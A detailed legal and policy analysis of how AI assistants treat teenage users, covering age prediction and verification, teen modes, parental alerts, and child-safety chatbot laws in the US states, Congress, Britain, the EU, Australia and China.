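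Adults already have a better option. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature lets users aged 18 or over (19 in Korea) choose one person to be told about a serious suicide concern. OpenAI describes no check that the adult who links to a teenager's account is a parent, so a teenager might be able to link to an aunt instead, but a controlling older boyfriend could also link to the account. Letting teenagers name a second adult, such as a school counsellor whose role OpenAI could confirm, would help both those who can't turn to a parent and those linked to such a boyfriend. It would do little for teenagers who have no adult to name.

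### Minors who claim to be adults

All of these arrangements take effect only once the company treats an account as a minor's or a parent links it. The table shows what may reveal that a 15-year-old gave an adult's birthday, and what happens then.

| Product | What may expose the false age | What the teenager then loses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Stating their age, subtler signs in the chat, or an app store's record | The account, unless they pass an age check |
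| Gemini | A model Google began testing in the US in 2025 to estimate whether users are over 18 | Adult settings |
| Meta AI | Meta's age prediction | AI characters and some answers |
| Character.AI | Its own age model, backed by Persona | Open-ended chat |
| ChatGPT | Age prediction, or a parent's invitation | Adult answers and some features |

Google announced its test in *New digital protections for kids, teens and parents*. If nothing reveals that a user is a teenager, every product in the table gives them the adult version, and parents receive no alerts from unlinked accounts. A supervised teenager can also avoid supervision. The 15-year-old with quiet hours could open a second ChatGPT account at 11 p.m. with an adult's birth date, and his mother would see only that the first account was idle.

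Excluding minors gives them the strongest reason to lie about their age, because they lose the whole product if they tell the truth. They can also lose access for mentioning their age when doing so would have made the answers safer. Claude became more careful with the testers it took for teenagers, but under Anthropic's rule, a 16-year-old who mentions her age while asking for help may lose her account. If she learns from this, she will leave her age out next time, and the model will answer her as an adult.

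## What United States law requires

The main federal law on children's data protects only children under 13, so a 16-year-old's rights against an assistant's maker depend mostly on which state she lives in. New York and California have passed the most detailed state laws, and both start to apply on 1 January 2027.

### The federal rule for under-13s

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is the reason many services set their minimum age at 13. It governs the collection of personal data, not what a chatbot tells a child. It covers online services aimed at children under 13, and general-audience services, such as ChatGPT, if they have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting data from such a child.

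A company has actual knowledge when it knows that a user is a child, not when it only should have guessed. It gains that knowledge if a child enters a true birth date, but not if the child enters a false one. COPPA doesn't require a general-audience service to investigate, so a company can reduce its legal risk by not asking users their age. A remark in a chat, such as "I'm in fifth grade", is harder to classify because the company's software has processed it but perhaps no employee has read it.

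When COPPA applies, the company has to tell a parent what data it collects and get verifiable consent before collecting it. Parents can review the data and have it deleted, and the company may keep it only as long as reasonably necessary.

Phones in California will send apps the user's age band. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that California law treats a developer that receives a band as actually knowing the user's age range. That doesn't settle what counts as knowledge under the federal law, but a company with an "under 13" signal on file would struggle to deny knowing that the user was a child.

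### California's first chatbot law

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It regulates "companion chatbots", which include products like Character.AI and any other system with human-like responses that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The lawyers Eichen and Leong expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what a system can do, not what it was built for. An assistant that remembers earlier chats and will act as a friend when asked seems to qualify. The definition excludes customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants.

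Under SB 243, companies must have a protocol for conversations about suicide with users of any age, and must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled. If they know a user is a minor, they must also tell the user that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

SB 243 doesn't require companies to find out which users are minors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* suggests that what a company "knows" may depend on what it collects about its users. As with COPPA, a company that collects less information may have fewer obligations.

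### Adam's Law

California closed that gap with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. It keeps the definition of a companion chatbot but lets companies choose between determining each user's age and giving every user the protections for children (anyone under 18). GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets out how each option works.

A company that checks ages has to start with the age band from the user's phone. If there isn't one, as will often happen on the web, the company must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law, which is to reasonably determine that the user is not a minor. The state attorney general is still writing the rules for that standard. Eichen and Leong report that the draft accepts facial analysis, government identification and cryptographic proofs, and rejects self-declaration. They don't mention inference from behaviour,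 so it isn't clear that OpenAI's age prediction would be enough on its own.

The other option would be very unattractive for an assistant because the protections include a limit of one hour per session and two hours per day, which the company can't lift until it actually knows that the user isn't a child. An adult who spends an afternoon drafting a report with ChatGPT would run into both limits.

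For companies that admit minors, most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027:

- **Before release:** they must assess the risks to children of each new or substantially modified chatbot, and take measures against the risks they find.
- **Default settings:** memory of earlier conversations and push notifications must be off, and the time limits on. Only a parent can change these settings, so a teenager with no linked parent is stuck with them. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the law appears to let a company leave memory on if it has effective guardrails.
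- **Conversation:** they must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour, including simulating romantic interest, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and attempting to diagnose or treat an illness.

Adam's Law would require changes to ChatGPT. It limits the use of a child's personal information to what is necessary for providing the service, protecting safety or meeting legal duties. ChatGPT's memory is on for teenagers with linked accounts in most regions, and OpenAI uses their chats to improve its models unless someone turns that off. Training a future model doesn't obviously fit any of the permitted purposes.

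The rules on suicide account for parents who are themselves a danger to the child, a problem neither OpenAI nor Meta has publicly addressed. If a company concludes that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a linked parent, offer the child a quick connection to a crisis line, or do both. It can notify the parent only if doing so doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child. A separate section covers children who have already seriously harmed themselves because of their conversations. It requires the company to notify a parent "if practicable" and has no exception for dangerous homes, so a child with an abusive parent would have less protection after harming themselves than before.

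The start dates leave another gap in protection. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's three duties towards known minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, but most of their replacements don't begin until July. The duty to determine age isn't delayed, so for six months companies may have to find out which users are children while having few duties towards them under either law. The suicide protocol for all users stays in force throughout.

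A company that keeps minors out avoids nearly all of these requirements. It has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so, but it doesn't have to assess risks, offer parental controls or undergo audits. Complying therefore takes less work for Anthropic, which limits Claude to adults, than for OpenAI, which has a teen mode, provided that Anthropic's age checks meet the new standard.

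### New York's twelve barred features

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, which gave companies about nine weeks to comply. The printed bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers any generative AI system that holds a conversation and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It calls these systems "AI companions", but the definition includes general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The bill exempts only internal business tools, and bots for customer service, research or technical assistance that can't discuss anything else.

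The law bars twelve features for minors. The table sets them beside the closest rules in Adam's Law.

| New York bars a chatbot from | Closest California rule |
|---|---|
| Suggesting it is a person or character that is human, alive or has human emotions | No claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority | No romantic interest, and no claim to understand the child through a special relationship |
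| Framing output as its own opinions, or making emotional appeals | No asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going |
| Flattery or sycophancy | No excessive praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context" |
| Raising the user's emotions unprompted | No encouraging reliance for emotional support |
| Using health or personal information from an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago | Memory off by default |
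| Deceiving minors about being a machine | Repeated notices that it is AI |
| Any other simulation of companionship, or deception of minors, that the attorney general identifies by regulation | None |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | No encouraging self-harm, disordered eating, or use of narcotics or alcohol |
| Encouraging secrecy about the chats, isolation or avoidance of help | No discouraging the child from telling an adult, and no help with hiding use |
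| Putting engagement ahead of its safety guardrails | No discouraging breaks, and time limits by default |
| Sexually explicit content | No obscene or sexual abuse material |

California requires reasonable measures to prevent most of these behaviours, so a single lapse does not necessarily break the law. New York prohibits the features outright and defines a feature by what the chatbot generates "at any point" in an interaction. On a literal reading, a single flattering reply to a 15-year-old would violate New York's law.

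Some of the bans cover ordinary help. A chatbot that plays Abraham Lincoln for a history lesson presents itself as a human character. One that introduces itself as "your maths tutor" implies a professional relationship. If a pupil asks which of two opening paragraphs is better and the chatbot answers "I prefer the second", that answer is framed as an opinion, though "the second states its argument sooner" probably isn't.

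The limit on memory has a more serious drawback. An assistant couldn't use a teenager's earlier mentions of skipped meals to recognise a problem, and it may not be able to ask how she is feeling unless that counts as a direct response to her message. New York's legislators evidently judged that a chatbot that remembers a teenager's troubles does more harm by deepening attachment than good by noticing patterns, though there is little evidence either way.

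### Users whose age is unchecked

New York lets a company offer the barred features only if it has used a permitted method to check the user's age and does not actually know that the user is a minor. An adult who has never passed an age check therefore gets the restricted version, and it seems that anyone in New York who uses ChatGPT without logging in does too.

The Business Council of New York State, a lobby group for employers, objected to an earlier version of the bill in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. One of its arguments was that mandatory age checks contradict a standard of actual knowledge. In the final text, the duty to check stops a company from staying ignorant on purpose, while the knowledge standard protects a company that checked properly and was fooled. If a 15-year-old gets past a sound check by using his older brother's face, the company has apparently complied with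 the law.

Until the attorney general issues detailed rules, an age-assurance method must guard reasonably against circumvention and keep as little data as possible. A company can accept a user's claim to be a minor, but not a claim to be an adult. It must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the company. A selfie would meet this last requirement, as would an anonymous credential, even if its issuer had looked at a passport.

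The law doesn't expressly exclude age prediction. But OpenAI would have trouble arguing that its system is reasonable after the system failed to switch the accounts of the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers.

### Data and penalties

| Law | Rule on data | Who can bring a case | Penalty or damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA | Parental consent before collection, and deletion when the need ends | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | Civil penalties of up to about $53,000 per violation |
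| SB 243 | None on age checks, since it requires none | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
| SB 1119 | No sale of a child's chat data, and no advertising targeted with it | Public prosecutors, and harmed children or their parents | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, or actual damages in a family's suit |
| S9051B | Age-check data used for nothing else and deleted immediately | State attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation |

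New York's rule that information collected for an age check be deleted "immediately" could force a change at ChatGPT. Persona keeps selfies and documents for up to seven days, which probably doesn't meet that standard, and OpenAI stores the resulting date of birth or estimated age. OpenAI could presumably keep a note that the user is an adult, but a birth date copied from a passport seems to count as information collected for the check. The law exempts records that other New York or federal laws require.

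California, by contrast, requires companies to keep the relevant chats for at least three years after a serious self-harm incident or an alert to a parent. Those records could help a family in court, but they are also among the most sensitive data a company could expose in a breach.

A negligent violation of Adam's Law that affected 100,000 children would carry a maximum penalty of $500 million. New York doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a court would have to decide whether to count by user, conversation or reply. New York can also ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, which might worry a developer more than a fine.

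New York's law gives families no right of their own to sue. In California, they can sue under Adam's Law, but a claim for emotional harm requires serious emotional distress. Before passing the law, legislators removed punitive damages and a general duty to ensure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk to minors, according to the official summaries on CalMatters (2026).

Adam's Law also requires independent audits, the first by 2029 for chatbots already on the market. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032, but they still have to carry out the risk assessments and build the parental controls. The exemption partly addresses an objection from the American Innovators Network, which told the California Assembly that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups.

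### The dispute over the state laws

Supporters of legislation argue that voluntary protections last only as long as a company wants them. Senator Richard Blumenthal made this point about a federal bill, saying in remarks published by his office that after social media he was "done with 'trust us'". OpenAI's erotic mode gives his argument some support, since the company shelved it voluntarily and could revive it. A statute also binds companies that have made no promises.

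The campaign group Tech Oversight (2026), which urged Hochul to sign the New York bill unchanged, wrote that chatbots are driving young people to self-harm, disordered eating and suicide. The lawsuits against OpenAI allege this, but no court has yet found it to be true in those cases. Legislators can act on a serious risk without such proof.

Critics have a strong argument that the New York law's wording is unclear. In LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The statute doesn't define flattery. Praise for a correct answer shouldn't count, but a company facing penalties of $25,000 per violation may prefer a chatbot that never praises anyone. The attorney general could clarify much of this through regulations.

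*New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an industry group's warning that teenagers could lose tutoring tools. The New York law does not ban a tutor that explains algebra without a persona, but companies may still shut teenagers out because that may be cheaper than removing twelve features and defending the result. California's exemption for companies that exclude minors strengthens that incentive. OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep serving its many teenage users, but a small homework app may not.

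Ambrose counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and worries that a patchwork of state laws will complicate compliance without protecting children. So far the laws overlap considerably. Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, and Eichen and Leong expect largely the same techniques to satisfy Colorado and California. The rules on behaviour differ more. California lets parents turn a teenager's memory setting back on, but New York doesn't let parents consent to the uses of memory it bars. A company could run a separate version for each state or apply the strictest rule everywhere, which would extend New York's limits to teenagers in Ohio.

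### Congress and the state laws

The GUARD Act, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require AI chatbots nationwide to verify users' ages and to tell all users that they are not human and have no professional credentials. It would ban AI companions for minors and make companies criminally liable if their chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. A general-purpose assistant would have to meet the age-check and disclosure requirements even if it did not count as an AI companion. Whether minors could still use it would depend on how broadly courts read that term. Civil liberties groups told The Record that the bill's language is too broad (*Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*).

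The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, and it went onto the Senate's calendar in May. It has not become law, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January.

The Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes a different measure, which would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). In November Hawley also introduced a bill to stop companies from forcing cases about minors harmed online into private arbitration. That could matter for Adam's Law, because an assistant's terms of use could otherwise keep a family's lawsuit out of court.

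The House passed its own package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117 in June. It left out the duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee later advanced four competing bills, some of which deal with chatbots.

Congress could also override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft in June proposed suspending them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The same month, the White House offered to back federal online safety laws and age verification in exchange for blocking state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies. None of these has passed. The president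 can't repeal state laws by executive order, but President Trump's order of December 2025 opposed state AI laws in general and told officials to leave child safety out of their proposal for overriding them.

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the November midterm elections won't end the patchwork of state laws, though they could bring a federal standard. For now, companies have to prepare for those laws.

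### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the power of federal, state and local governments to restrict speech, and minors have free-speech rights too. Two Supreme Court decisions support different conclusions about assistants.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. It held that games are protected speech and that a state can't create a new category of speech to keep from children. The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, so California had to show that it served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. The law failed partly because California's studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression. Most of the research on teenagers' emotional dependence on AI also shows at most a correlation.

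In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. States may keep such material from minors, and the Court treated age checks as an ordinary way to do this, with only an incidental burden on adults. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Three justices dissented and would have applied strict scrutiny, which is harder for a law to pass.

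*Paxton* strongly supports a state's power to require an age check before an assistant writes erotica. It gives much weaker support for requiring one before the assistant offers an opinion about an essay, since teenagers have a right to read opinions. New York's bans on opinions and flattery therefore seem more vulnerable to legal challenge than its ban on sexually explicit content. The state could reply that it is regulating a deceptive product, because a chatbot has no opinions. It could add that adults who haven't had their age checked lose only some of the assistant's features. Time limits and switched-off notifications are even easier to defend as rules about design.

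All of this assumes that a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to decide whether it is. The parties later settled. Even if software has no rights of its own, its makers may have a right to publish its output and users a right to receive it.

The closest ruling so far concerns app stores. Texas passed a law requiring them to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads any app, including an assistant. In December 2025, just before the law was due to take effect, Judge Robert Pitman blocked it with a preliminary order. He compared it to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's permission for each child's purchase. Texas appealed. California's age-band law is less strict because it requires neither proof of age nor consent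 to each download.

No court appears to have ruled on New York's law or Adam's Law, neither of which is yet in force. Adam's Law takes its standard for web users from California's 2024 social media law, whose age checks the trade group NetChoice has challenged in court. A federal appeals court found that challenge premature in 2025 because the checks didn't start until 2027, but that reason will no longer apply from 1 January 2027.

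## What the law requires in Britain, the European Union, Australia and China

Britain, the European Union and Australia mostly regulate assistants through online safety laws designed for social media, search engines and pornography sites. Whether such a law covers an assistant can depend on a secondary feature, such as web search. China has written separate rules for AI that behaves like a person.

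### Britain's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to assess and reduce risks to their users, especially children. It covers services where users share content with each other, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornographic images, video or audio. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it.

According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot that doesn't let users interact with each other, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. ChatGPT searches the web, so the act appears to cover at least that part of it. A homework app built on the same model without web search could fall outside the act, even if it gave a 14-year-old a starvation diet.

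An assistant covered by the act doesn't necessarily have to check ages. The act requires "highly effective" age assurance for pornography, and for user-to-user services that allow certain other material, such as content that encourages suicide. Search services have a looser duty to minimise the risk of children finding such material. The pornography duties exclude text-only content, so the act might not require an age check for written erotica if OpenAI revived its plan to offer it.

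Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* sets four criteria for a highly effective age check. The check must be technically accurate (right about people's ages in tests), robust (still right in real conditions, including when children try to cheat), reliable (consistent, and based on trustworthy evidence) and fair (not much worse for some groups than for others). Ofcom settled these criteria in January 2025 without setting a minimum score for any of them.

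Ofcom lists methods that can qualify. In October 2026, it drew up a shorter list for the government's planned ban on social media for under-16s (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK social media ban*).

| Method | Can show a user is 18 | Can show a user is 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID matched to a live face | Yes | Yes |
| Bank records | Yes | Yes |
| Digital identity service | Yes | Yes |
| Facial age estimation | Yes | Yes, preferably with a second check |
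| Credit card, mobile network or email check | Yes | No |
| Self-declaration | No | No |
| Age inference, where children must be kept out | No | No |

The last row affects OpenAI, which relies on age inference. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) rejects inference as a way to keep children out because it works only after a child has signed up and used the service for a while. That matches what happened to the testers who spent a week telling ChatGPT they were 13. The objection is weaker for a service that admits teenagers and only needs to decide which version to give them, though children still go unprotected until the service infers their age.

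The British culture department (DCMS) expects many adults not to need a new age check under the social media ban, for example because their account is more than 16 years old (*Fact sheet*, 2026). Account age wouldn't yet help ChatGPT's users, because the product launched in November 2022 and its first accounts will be 16 years old only in late 2038.

Baker (2026), writing on the Open Rights Group's social network, objects that the list for 16 leaves out age signals from Apple, Google and Microsoft, which could save people from giving their data to another company. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told the BBC that platforms could choose what worked for them if it protected privacy and data, but that doesn't answer Baker's objection if these signals aren't on the list. A signal that relies on a parent's unchecked answer, as California's will, is self-declaration, which Ofcom rightly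 rejects. Ofcom would have much less reason to reject a signal based on an earlier document check.

### Britain's attempt to close the gap

Two relevant UK acts became law on 29 April 2026. The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act lets ministers restrict children's use of online services. Both depend on later regulations, so neither immediately gave the homework app new duties towards its 14-year-old users.

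In DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), published in July, the technology department set out how it intends to regulate chatbots:

- **Sexual content:** under-18s would lose access to chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content, and other chatbots couldn't offer them sexually explicit roleplay.
- **Breaks:** chatbots would have to impose regular breaks on all under-18s. An expert panel will help decide how long and how frequent these should be.
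- **Mental health advice:** the government would act against chatbots that give children harmful advice, and might ban children from some of them.
- **Illegal content:** every chatbot would have to act on it, including those now outside the Online Safety Act.

These are still plans, and the department has not yet defined which chatbots they cover, though it has promised to exempt typical business and customer service bots. It expects to introduce the regulations within a year of July 2026. The promise on illegal content does not cover content that is harmful but lawful. A severe diet plan for a teenager is usually lawful, so a chatbot outside the act could still provide one unless ministers also extend the duties on content harmful to children.

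The strongest objection is to how ministers will make these changes. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* quotes a critic who complained about the use of such wide-ranging powers. In the House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a speaker asked for the equivalent of the super-affirmative procedure, which gives Parliament time to examine and comment on a draft before voting. The government mainly argues that children need protection quickly. That is a fair reason to use regulations to set the length of a break, but a weaker reason to use them to redefine which services the act covers.

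A lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’* makes a different complaint, that special rules for chatbots would add to a law that is already too prescriptive. The three conditions for falling outside the act support his point about complexity, but they are also a reason to change the law, because adding or removing web search changes a chatbot's legal duties without affecting how safe its advice to a child is.

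### Ofcom's first AI cases

Ofcom's early cases against AI services have mostly involved sexual images and companions. In November 2025, Ofcom (2025) fined Itai Tech £50,000 because its site Undress.cc, which digitally removes clothes from photos, lacked highly effective age checks. It fined the company another £5,000 for failing to comply with a request for information. Ofcom took into account that Itai Tech had blocked British visitors soon after the investigation began.

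On 15 January 2026, Ofcom opened a case against Novi, whose site Joi.com offers AI characters. Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) concerns the site's age checks and whether Novi properly assessed children's access to it. The case was still open in June.

In January 2026, Ofcom also opened an investigation into X over its Grok chatbot, according to Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*. But Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* reports that Ofcom acknowledged it lacked sufficient powers to act against Grok's tool for undressing people in photos. None of these cases tests what an assistant may tell a 15-year-old about drugs, dieting or self-harm.

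### The European Union's platform guidelines

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. On 14 July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how to do this. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them as a benchmark for compliance, according to the National Law Review. Most companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover are exempt.

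5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025) points out that a platform can't avoid its duties under Article 28.1 by barring minors in its terms if it does nothing effective to keep them out. OpenAI argued in the Raine case that its terms required a parent's consent, but that defence would not help a platform much under Article 28.1.

However, the act defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' content and spreads it to the public. Instagram does this, so the guidelines cover Meta AI inside Instagram. Under the guidelines, platforms should not turn on chatbots automatically for minors or entice minors to use them, and should warn minors that talking to a chatbot differs from talking to a person. Article 28 probably doesn't apply to a private conversation with ChatGPT, because the conversation isn't spread to the public.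 A 15-year-old asking about self-harm could therefore get more protection from the guidelines when using Meta AI in Instagram than when using ChatGPT in its own app.

The EU's AI Act also applies to both products. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age in ways that distort their behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban covers a chatbot that manipulates a lonely child into self-harm, but it has a high threshold and doesn't specify how companies should find out which users are children.

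### Data protection and profiling in the EU

The Digital Services Act bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. It doesn't require platforms to process extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. A company that knows less about its users therefore has fewer advertising restrictions, much as under COPPA in the United States, though it still has to make its platform safe for minors.

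The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how an assistant's maker can identify minors. Age prediction is a form of profiling, because software evaluates people from their behaviour. The company needs a legal basis for it, must use no more data than necessary and, in many cases, must respect users' right to object. The GDPR's preamble says children should not be subject to decisions made solely by software that have legal or similarly serious effects. Closing a 15-year-old's account without human review is more likely to count than moving her into teen mode, which probably isn't serious enough.

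Privacy groups mainly object that protecting children this way means collecting data about everyone. The Commission replies that the guidelines call for age assurance that is "non-intrusive" as well as accurate, reliable, robust and non-discriminatory, and it is backing an anonymous age-verification app. That reply is most convincing for a one-off proof of age. Continuous age prediction is harder to call non-intrusive because it improves as the company records more of a user's habits.

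The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, commented on a draft of the guidelines and offered to advise on age assurance (EDPB, 2025). It called its comments preliminary because the deadline was tight, so they don't settle whether a system like OpenAI's is acceptable.

Italy's data protection regulator temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, partly because OpenAI barred under-13s in its terms but didn't check users' ages. This was the first prominent action against an assistant over children's ages. OpenAI restored the service in April after it began asking new Italian users for their date of birth. The regulator accepted self-declaration as a first step but wanted an age-verification system to follow.

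In November 2025, the European Parliament called for an EU-wide minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if a parent agrees. The vote isn't binding, because only the Commission can propose such a law. The effect on general-purpose assistants would depend on how the law defined an AI companion. Under a definition like California's, a 14-year-old might need a parent's permission to use ChatGPT, even for schoolwork.

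### Australia's codes and its minimum age

Australia has two separate sets of age rules. The Age-Restricted Material Codes protect under-18s from certain content, including content from chatbots. The social media minimum age stops under-16s from having accounts on certain platforms.

Industry groups drafted the codes, and the eSafety Commissioner registered the last six in September 2025. According to eSafety's *Frequently asked questions about access to online porn and other adult content*, most of these took effect on 9 March 2026. Search engines had until 27 June to introduce age checks for logged-in users, and app stores had until 9 September to check the ages of people downloading apps rated for adults.

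eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* lists generative AI systems among the services that must take "meaningful steps" to protect children from age-inappropriate content. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, has been more specific about companion chatbots. They must either prevent the service from generating material such as sexually explicit content or use appropriate age assurance, eSafety reports, and must provide crisis and mental health information. A company that disobeys a direction to comply can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

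A company that blocks sexual content for everyone can therefore avoid checking ages for that purpose. This makes a single safe model for all ages practical, although it would refuse adults too. The codes are narrower than a full teen mode because they deal with kinds of content. For example, a chatbot that tells a lonely 13-year-old "I missed you" hasn't produced anything sexually explicit.

The minimum-age law took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires platforms with a significant purpose of enabling social interaction between users to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts. Parents can't consent to an exception, and platforms can't make government ID the only way to prove age. The maximum penalty for a company is also A$49.5 million. Children and their parents face no penalty.

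This law generally doesn't cover stand-alone assistants, because their users are talking to software rather than to other people. A 14-year-old Australian may lose her Instagram account but keep her ChatGPT account, though the codes limit the explicit material she can get from the chatbot.

Regulators under the two laws also disagree about age inference. In June 2026, *Letter from Oliver Griffiths to Ollie Ilott* (Griffiths, 2026) gave Ofcom's view that companies were using inference to meet their obligations in Australia, but that the evidence didn't yet show it could deliver an effective and private under-16 ban. The same software might count as a reasonable step in Australia without qualifying as highly effective in Britain.

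eSafety's first action against AI companions was a demand for information. In October 2025, before the chatbot rules took effect, it sent legal notices to four companies, including the maker of Character.AI. That company reported that it had made or planned improvements such as age assurance and limits on open-ended chat, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Character Technologies* (2026). Such notices can reveal weak protections without the regulator having to prove a breach first.

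Australia let companies write their own rules, which is an obvious ground for objection. eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) says the codes were "drafted by industry, for industry", but adds that the public was consulted and that eSafety registered them because they provided appropriate safeguards. The commissioner's power to refuse a code lends some support to this defence. In 2023 she rejected two earlier codes on illegal material and replaced them with her own standards.

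### China's minor mode and rules for human-like AI

China's minor mode began with online services other than AI assistants. Regulations in force since January 2024 require providers of games, livestreaming, video and social networking to offer minors a version with controls on time and spending. Guidelines from November 2024 extend minor mode to whole devices, so that a parent can turn it on once for the phone, its app store and participating apps. Like California's age bands, this relies on someone setting up the phone correctly.

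Chinese companies also start with more information about their users, because the law requires real-name registration for many online services, usually through a phone number linked to an identity document. A provider may not need to guess a user's age from clues such as homework questions, though a child using a grandmother's account would still appear to be an older adult. Registration also leaves users with much less anonymity.

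The newer rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to the administration's news release, cited in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026), they cover public AI services that simulate human personality and provide sustained emotional interaction. A companion app clearly qualifies. An assistant that only corrects essays seems not to, but one that gives a teenager emotional support every night after a break-up might.

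China bars AI companion and emotional interaction services from generating content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits, according to China Daily's *New rules on AI set to protect minors* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) also lists requirements on emotional dependence and addiction.

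The December 2025 draft, summarised in GMT8 Press' *Cyberspace Administration* (2025), required a minor mode with regular reminders and time limits, and a guardian's explicit consent before a service offered emotional companionship to a minor. It also required providers to switch users they suspected of being minors into that mode and give them a way to appeal. OpenAI follows much the same sequence for ChatGPT, but as company policy.

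Critics could object that the wording is too broad. A sad story can provoke an extreme emotional response, and a cautious company might refuse to discuss a grandparent's death with a 12-year-old. An official from the Cyberspace Administration described the aim as promoting the sound development and regulated use of human-like AI, according to Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), but that aim doesn't define the limit for companies. Vague rules are also riskier in a country where the same regulator censors political speech.

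### Setting an outcome or prescribing a method

A law can require a result, such as keeping children away from pornography, or prescribe the means, such as a break every hour. Britain's age-check standard and Australia's codes mostly require results, while the Chinese draft and Britain's planned breaks prescribe means. Dawes defends Ofcom's flexibility by arguing that countries with strict rules for pornography sites found that the rules did not work.

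Flexible laws help when technology changes quickly. A law that had required estimating age from voice with a particular model would have failed when OpenAI retired that model. But a law that requires a result is hard to enforce unless it sets a number. Suppose an assistant's face check lets through 8% of 17-year-olds and turns away half of 20-year-olds. Under Ofcom's criteria, the company would know what to measure, but it might not learn until an investigation began whether 8% was low enough or whether it had rejected too many adults.

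Compliance with a prescribed method is easier to check. A regulator can open an account as a 15-year-old and see whether the break appears after an hour. But this doesn't show whether the break helps, and a company can comply fully even if the teenager waits five minutes and carries on.

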